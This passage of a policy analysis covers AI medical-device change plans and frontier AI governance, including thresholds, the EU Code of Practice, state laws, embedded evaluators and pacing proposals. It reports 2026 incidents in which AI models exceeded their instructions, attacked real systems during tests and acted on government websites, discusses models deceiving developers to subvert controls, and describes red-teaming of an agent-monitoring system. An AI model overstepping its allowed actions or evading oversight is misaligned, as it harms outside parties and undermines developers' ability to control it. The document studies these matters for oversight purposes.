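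The documentation must explain how the system will continue to comply, but Article 43(4) does not spell out a test protocol with performance limits the way the device regulators do. The larger difference is who checks the plan. An independent body will assess many AI medical devices, whereas the provider of a hiring tool usually does its own assessment. That provider could write a list of future changes, approve it and rely on it without outside approval, and an authority might see the document only after a complaint.

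Device makers must comply with the EU's medical-device law as well as the AI Act, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) predicts that this will disappoint some of them. An update that avoids a new assessment under the AI Act may still need one under the medical-device law. The AI Act's duties for medical devices do not start until August 2028, so companies have not yet had to rely on this exemption.

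### Holding a manufacturer to its forecast

A change plan requires a much easier forecast than most AI rules do. The maker of the fracture tool has to predict only how it will change one product over the next few years, not how AI in general will develop. It knows the product better than any official and controls most of the changes. If it fails to foresee a change, that change goes through the ordinary review, so the mistake delays the change but does not let an untested product into hospitals.

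A manufacturer might respond by listing every change it can imagine. Regulators can refuse vague entries, and IMDRF suggests limiting the number of changes so that officials can review them properly. IMDRF also sees the plans as a source for horizon scanning. Few other horizon-scanning methods give officials such direct evidence of what companies intend. If ten companies plan to adapt their products to the same new scanner, for example, a regulator can start examining that scanner's images before the updates arrive.

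A plan covers changes to the product, but harm can also come from changes in how it is used. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes delegates' discussion of DeepX AI, which supports decisions about possible skin cancer. The company asked whether a plan could let it gradually reduce how often a clinician confirms the tool's results. This might not alter the model, but errors a clinician would have caught could reach patients. Delegates thought reduced oversight was more likely to count as a significant change, but could not say exactly where the boundary lay.

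An overall limit can also hide poor results for some patients. If 5% of cancers occur in people with darker skin, a tool that finds 70% of those cancers and 95% of cancers in people with lighter skin has an overall rate of nearly 94%, so it would pass a 90% limit. DeepX proposed setting out in advance how to retrain the model when monitoring reveals such a gap. Delegates supported the idea in principle, though Britain has too few images of darker skin and synthetic images could amplify existing bias.

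Eye2Gene needs a more flexible plan because scientists keep discovering genes that cause eye disease. A fixed set of test cases becomes less representative with each gene the company adds, but replacing the set changes the standard the regulator agreed to. The diseases are also rare, and genetic confirmation can take a long time or prove inconclusive. The fracture tool has none of these difficulties because it has many patients, a clear task and an answer that radiologists can usually agree on within days.

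### When a supplier updates the model

Safe Summarisation is a harder case because it runs on a large language model. The NHS's *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock* describes a test that used synthetic data, partly to find out whether a plan could include replacing the model with an updated version.

The team's trial plan covered changes to the model, its instructions, its reference data and the monitoring system. Each type of change had a trigger, evidence requirements and a person who had to approve it. The team used the same measures, such as completeness and the rate of invented content, to monitor the tool and to decide whether a change could proceed. This is sensible because a company cannot easily approve an update on one measure and then ignore its failure on another once the tool is in use.

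Most workshop delegates accepted that a plan could cover small changes to the instructions, but thought that switching to another version of the underlying model would usually fall outside it. The Safe Summarisation team found that such a switch could be major or minor, depending on whether the new model came from the same family and reasoned in the same way. The manufacturer may struggle to judge this, since it did not train either model.

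It therefore cannot describe the planned change properly and can only promise to adopt the supplier's next model if that model passes certain tests. So the regulator approves the tests without knowing what the change will be. This is reasonable if the tests cover nearly everything that could go wrong, as tests of a fracture tool nearly do. But a hospital summary can omit an allergy, include a made-up dose or leave the most important finding until the last paragraph, and an average score may not reveal any of these errors.

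Manufacturers can use another AI model to grade the summaries, but it may miss the same kinds of errors that the first model makes. The MHRA concluded that this method is not enough by itself, so clinicians also have to check a sample. Checking 1,000 summaries at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours for every update.

When a new version of the fracture tool fails a test, hospitals keep using the old one. A company that rents a language model can offer this fallback only while the supplier still provides the old model. If the supplier gives three months' notice before withdrawing it and testing the replacement takes four, the hospital will spend at least a month without an approved version. Delegates noted that staffing and working practices change once a hospital depends on software, which is the entrenchment Collingridge described, so the hospital may not be able to return to writing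 summaries by hand either.

A supplier could also change the model without announcing a new version. The manufacturer would then not know to run its tests, and might discover the change only when doctors began correcting more summaries.

Contracts could solve part of this by guaranteeing the manufacturer a fixed version, enough notice to test its replacement, and access to the old model until the new one passes. The manufacturer could also run a downloadable model on its own computers, where nobody else can change it. Under those conditions, and for a narrow task, a change plan could work for a product built on a general-purpose model. It would not work for a product that always uses the supplier's latest version, because the manufacturer would be committing to a development path that another company chooses.

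The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that commissioners asked whether a single plan could cover a whole category of technology. That might let a regulator examine a new language model once instead of repeating the work for 50 products. Each product would still need its own tests, since a model that summarises records well may perform badly when a different manufacturer uses it to assess symptoms.

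In its final recommendations, published in September 2026, the commission accepts that changes will become harder to identify and check before sale as devices become more adaptive. HTN reports that the commission wants the MHRA to create clear ways of authorising future changes and a staged route to market, in which well-prepared hospitals use a product under extra controls while its maker gathers evidence. The government has promised a separate response. In October the MHRA opened Phase 3 of the Airlock. The MHRA's *AI Airlock* says this phase will focus on monitoring devices after sale and overseeing them throughout their lives.

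## Rules for AI development before release

Medical-device regulators do their main checks just before a product goes on sale, and most tiers of the EU AI Act follow the same timing. In 2026, however, AI models took unauthorised actions during training, in tests and while their developers' own staff were using them. Lawmakers are now working out what to require of developers before there is a product to classify.

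### Incidents before release

The break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations, which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July, happened during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. In a closer analysis published in September, Anthropic's researchers edited one record to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, and the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked. Anthropic also found that its models never went beyond their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and did not try to conceal their actions.

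OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks. In ordinary office use by a limited number of staff, it failed in new ways that the company's pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI suspended access and built new tests from the failures.

OpenAI then interrupted training twice. In August it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen its research environments and monitoring, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains. From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models after agents had again exceeded their instructions.

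During the second pause, OpenAI also shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. On 9 October Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

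Only the decision about Astra came at the point where most laws place their checks. The other incidents caused little known damage, but the public knows about them mostly because the companies chose to disclose them. Britain's AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging "during AI development itself". The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in British regulation, including the lack of controls on training and internal use and the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model.

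### If a model can do this, then do that

Developers already used capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A capability threshold is a specified dangerous ability that triggers those safeguards when a model reaches it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published before its 2023 summit, advised companies to choose thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place.

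Suppose a developer worries that its models could help untrained people make a biological weapon. It writes harmless laboratory-planning tasks that require similar skills, and decides that if novices using the model complete 60% of them, it must filter dangerous requests and protect the model from theft. As with the change plan for a fracture tool, the developer sets the test and the response before it knows the result.

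The company also needs a warning line, because a model can improve between tests. If scores may rise by half from one test to the next, the company has to act at 40%, since that score could reach 60% by the next test. Anthropic switched on the stronger safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, although it had not established that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons.

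With a capability threshold, nobody has to predict when an ability will arrive or how much compute it will take, but someone still has to design a test that detects the ability and know which safeguards would work.

Most company thresholds take effect at release. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. It must also have safeguards in place during development only if the model reaches the next level, "Critical", whether or not it plans to release the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also finds commitments to halt development in such policies, and timetables for testing models before, during and after development.

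### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models turns these company policies into commitments to a regulator. The Code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. Its chapter on safety and security names four dangers that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

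For each danger, the signatory defines measurable risk tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier will require. At least one tier must be higher than any its model has reached. The signatory runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

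The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached so far, and to give their assumptions and uncertainties. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities. For example, a developer whose best model is in the second of four tiers for hacking might estimate a 30% chance of having a third-tier model within six months and a 70% chance within a year. The AI Office could then ask to see the third-tier safeguards while there is still time to improve them.

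A wrong forecast does limited harm here because the safeguards become due when a model reaches the tier, whatever date the developer gave. If the third-tier model arrives after two months, officials lose most of their warning, but the safeguards are still required. The AI Office could score the forecasts afterwards, but outsiders may not be able to, since a signatory gives the full document to the office and can publish a summary.

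The Code's commitments cover a model's whole life, but companies may interpret them more narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company follows both the Code and California's law, applies its risk process to models the company has released. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models. If it does not, the AI Office would have trouble punishing a company for breaking the Code's voluntary commitments on them.

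### California, New York and Illinois

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in American states and abroad that frontier developers should publish safety frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading American example. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk, how they test for them and what they do when a model reaches one. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

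SB 53 covers earlier stages of development than most product laws. The developer's framework must cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the developer's oversight, and the developer normally sends the state's emergency office a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer chooses the framework's thresholds, and the law gives California no power to reject them as too high.

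New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, which would have barred large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this with text close to California's. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
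|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the thresholds | The developer, following set criteria | The developer | The developer |
| Forecast of the next risk tier | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | Normally required | The developer describes how it uses them | The developer describes how it uses them |
| If risks are unacceptable | The developer must not proceed | It must follow its own framework | It must follow its own framework |
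| Deadline for reporting an incident | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Neither of the other states requires this outside check.

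In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and her co-authors describe the law as a response to the evidence dilemma. The state lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials ways to verify it, so that legislators will know more when they write the next law. That is a sensible use of a first law, but SB 53's definition of a reportable incident excludes some of the most useful evidence.

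Most of the incidents California counts as critical involve a death, an injury or an actual catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model that submits something to a government website without permission, and hurts nobody, would probably not qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an early federal draft would have counted incidents that caused no harm but left out the deception scenario. A better definition would include both harmless incidents and deception, because near misses give regulators evidence without anyone being harmed.

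### Thresholds that their authors can rewrite

A developer can also change its thresholds or what it has promised to do when a model crosses one. Anthropic had long been committed to pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

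The argument may be right, but it applies whenever a pause would be costly, which is when the commitment was supposed to matter. Some revision is reasonable, since a threshold from 2023 may concern an ability that turned out to be harmless. But SB 53 only requires an AI developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, whereas most revisions of a medical device's change plan will probably need a new approval.

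The people who apply the thresholds within a company may not make the final decision either. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees those leaders.

Even a developer that keeps its promises depends on its tests. As OpenAI found with the long-task model, a test can miss a problem that a few weeks of real use will reveal. Tests also saturate. If the threshold is a score of 60% and the last three models scored 94%, 96% and 97%, all three crossed it, but the developer can't tell from the scores whether the newest is slightly more dangerous than the first or far more so. METR has also struggled to keep its tasks hard enough.

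Most thresholds also measure ability, while many of the 2026 incidents were about conduct. OpenAI, for example, shelved Astra over its conduct rather than its knowledge of viruses. A threshold for hacking skill would not distinguish a model that asks before entering someone else's computer from an equally skilled one that does not. The Code allows signatories to include a model's tendencies in their risk tiers but does not require it. Tendencies are also harder to test than abilities because they may appear only in long tasks under realistic conditions.

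In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should need structured safety documents to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments that nuclear and aviation engineers must make. Unlike a threshold, a safety case requires the developer to show that the run is safe enough, even if no test has found a danger. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make a safety case as rigorous as an aircraft manufacturer's, because each generation of models has abilities that engineers did not expect.

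### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished or nearly finished models over the internet. They could not see how a developer's staff used a model, what its agents were allowed to do or whether anyone read the alarms. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with roughly the access of an employee in a similar job. Other industries have long had similar arrangements. Charnock and colleagues point to resident inspectors at nuclear plants, banks and meat factories.

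In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

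Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to stay permanently. They recommend that evaluators first examine how a developer monitors its agents, what it lets them do, and whether its models remain aligned with its intentions throughout development. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least quarterly. The company could remove sensitive passages, but not merely embarrassing ones, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the removed material affected their conclusions.

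Anthropic gave six METR employees this kind of access in October, and in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The early results are mixed. METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic showed that a company can let evaluators see important evidence and still redact most of it from what the public reads. There are also few evaluators, and a company can decline to invite them back. The obvious remedy is for Congress to require independent monitors at every company, as Schiff (2026) proposes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*.

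Embedded evaluators have an advantage over a threshold in foreseeing harm because they can investigate problems that nobody listed in advance. For example, an evaluator who notices that staff routinely ignore one kind of alarm can look into it the same day. But evaluators who spend every day with the engineers may come to share the engineers' assumptions, as officials in a sandbox may. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although developers worry that they would carry secrets to competitors.

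### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

The other new proposals concern models that help to build their successors. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* reports an experiment in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. The models achieved a 97% improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers who worked for a similar time, five to seven days. The experiment covered one problem with a measurable answer, so it does not prove that AI can run a laboratory. But it does make it plausible that developers' internal use of their models could lead to sudden progress. When models build better models without human guidance, the process is called recursive self-improvement.

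Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to slow AI development. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would combine risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators with limits on the pace of development. One limit would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is starting with an experimental wait of 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier". The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment.

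A rough calculation shows how much such a wait would slow research. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and the newest model makes its research 1.5 times as fast as people working alone. During the wait, staff may use the previous model, which makes research 1.3 times as fast.

average speed = (days waiting × 1.3 + remaining days × 1.5) / 120

| Wait | Average research speed | Speed lost |
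|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | – |
| 14 days | 1.48 | under 2% |
| 90 days | 1.35 | 10% |

A two-week wait would hardly slow the company down. The wait is useful because it gives testers time to find a flaw before the model can pass it on to a successor, but two weeks is short for that. METR's first visit to Anthropic took three weeks and covered part of one system. The longer wait makes a larger difference, and the effect would grow if each model were a much better researcher than the last.

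A waiting period requires less prediction than any threshold, because officials can delay a new model's use without knowing what it can do. But they would have to define a "much stronger" model, and a company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Inspectors would also need access inside the company to know which model its researchers were using, so the proposal depends on embedded evaluators or something like them.

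### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
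|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Lori Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal use as well as release |
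| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Position on 4 December | Revised bill, no longer formally bipartisan | New bill | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presented the July version as a national, risk-based framework. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised bill.

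The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act first outlined it on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The act fits the incidents of 2026 best. It would have covered the OpenAI model that failed during internal use, whereas a licence for release would have come too late. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would start only after 18 months. At METR's latest doubling rate, the length of task that AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

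All the bills depend on having enough competent evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says of a similar plan that a mandatory test before release constrains developers only to the extent that the testing agency can keep up. It suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new private testing industry, since there are roughly five leading companies to examine. The White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, so some checking may begin before Congress votes.

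None of the bills is law, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### The dispute over pacing

Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models. Competition pushes them to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He opposes stopping altogether, since authoritarian governments might then build powerful AI first and everyone would lose its benefits. He says that six weeks is a long time because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He wants legislation because the leading companies would have to slow down together.

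Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who had criticised the proposed 10^25 cutoff, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable in principle. If compliance costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 20% for a start-up with $100 million. A mandatory delay could also protect whichever company is ahead when it begins.

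But much depends on how legislators write the rules. A revenue test like California's would exempt the start-up from the heaviest duties. Lotz also reports that Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, whereas a company seeking the lightest possible rules would normally ask Congress to override the states.

Other critics think Anthropic's proposals have been too weak. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The November outline goes further and would let the government block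 risky training, so the criticism may have had some effect.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but does not want the companies in the race to set its pace. He points out that Anthropic was winning when Amodei made his first proposal, and that it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The objection holds even if Amodei is sincere, because an honest executive will still find it easier to see the dangers of a rival's shortcut than those of the company's own.

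Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, would put more of the effort into society's resilience, its capacity to withstand and recover from harm, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They think AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

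This approach is appealing because it doesn't require people to foresee how AI will develop. A hospital's managers, for example, only need to foresee that somebody might attack it. If the hospital can restore its records in one day instead of three weeks after a cyberattack, it avoids about 95% of the disruption. It gets the same benefit whether the attacker used a model above or below a compute threshold, a downloadable model from another country or no AI at all.

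Resilience also requires some foresight, because a hospital that has prepared for lost records may not be ready for an epidemic. It works badly against harms that spread faster than people can respond or that nobody can reverse, which are the harms Amodei and the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act fear most. A check during development is more useful against those. Cyberattacks and fraud, however, will continue even if every leading developer behaves perfectly, and a government could start paying for better defences against them without waiting for agreement about the pace of AI.
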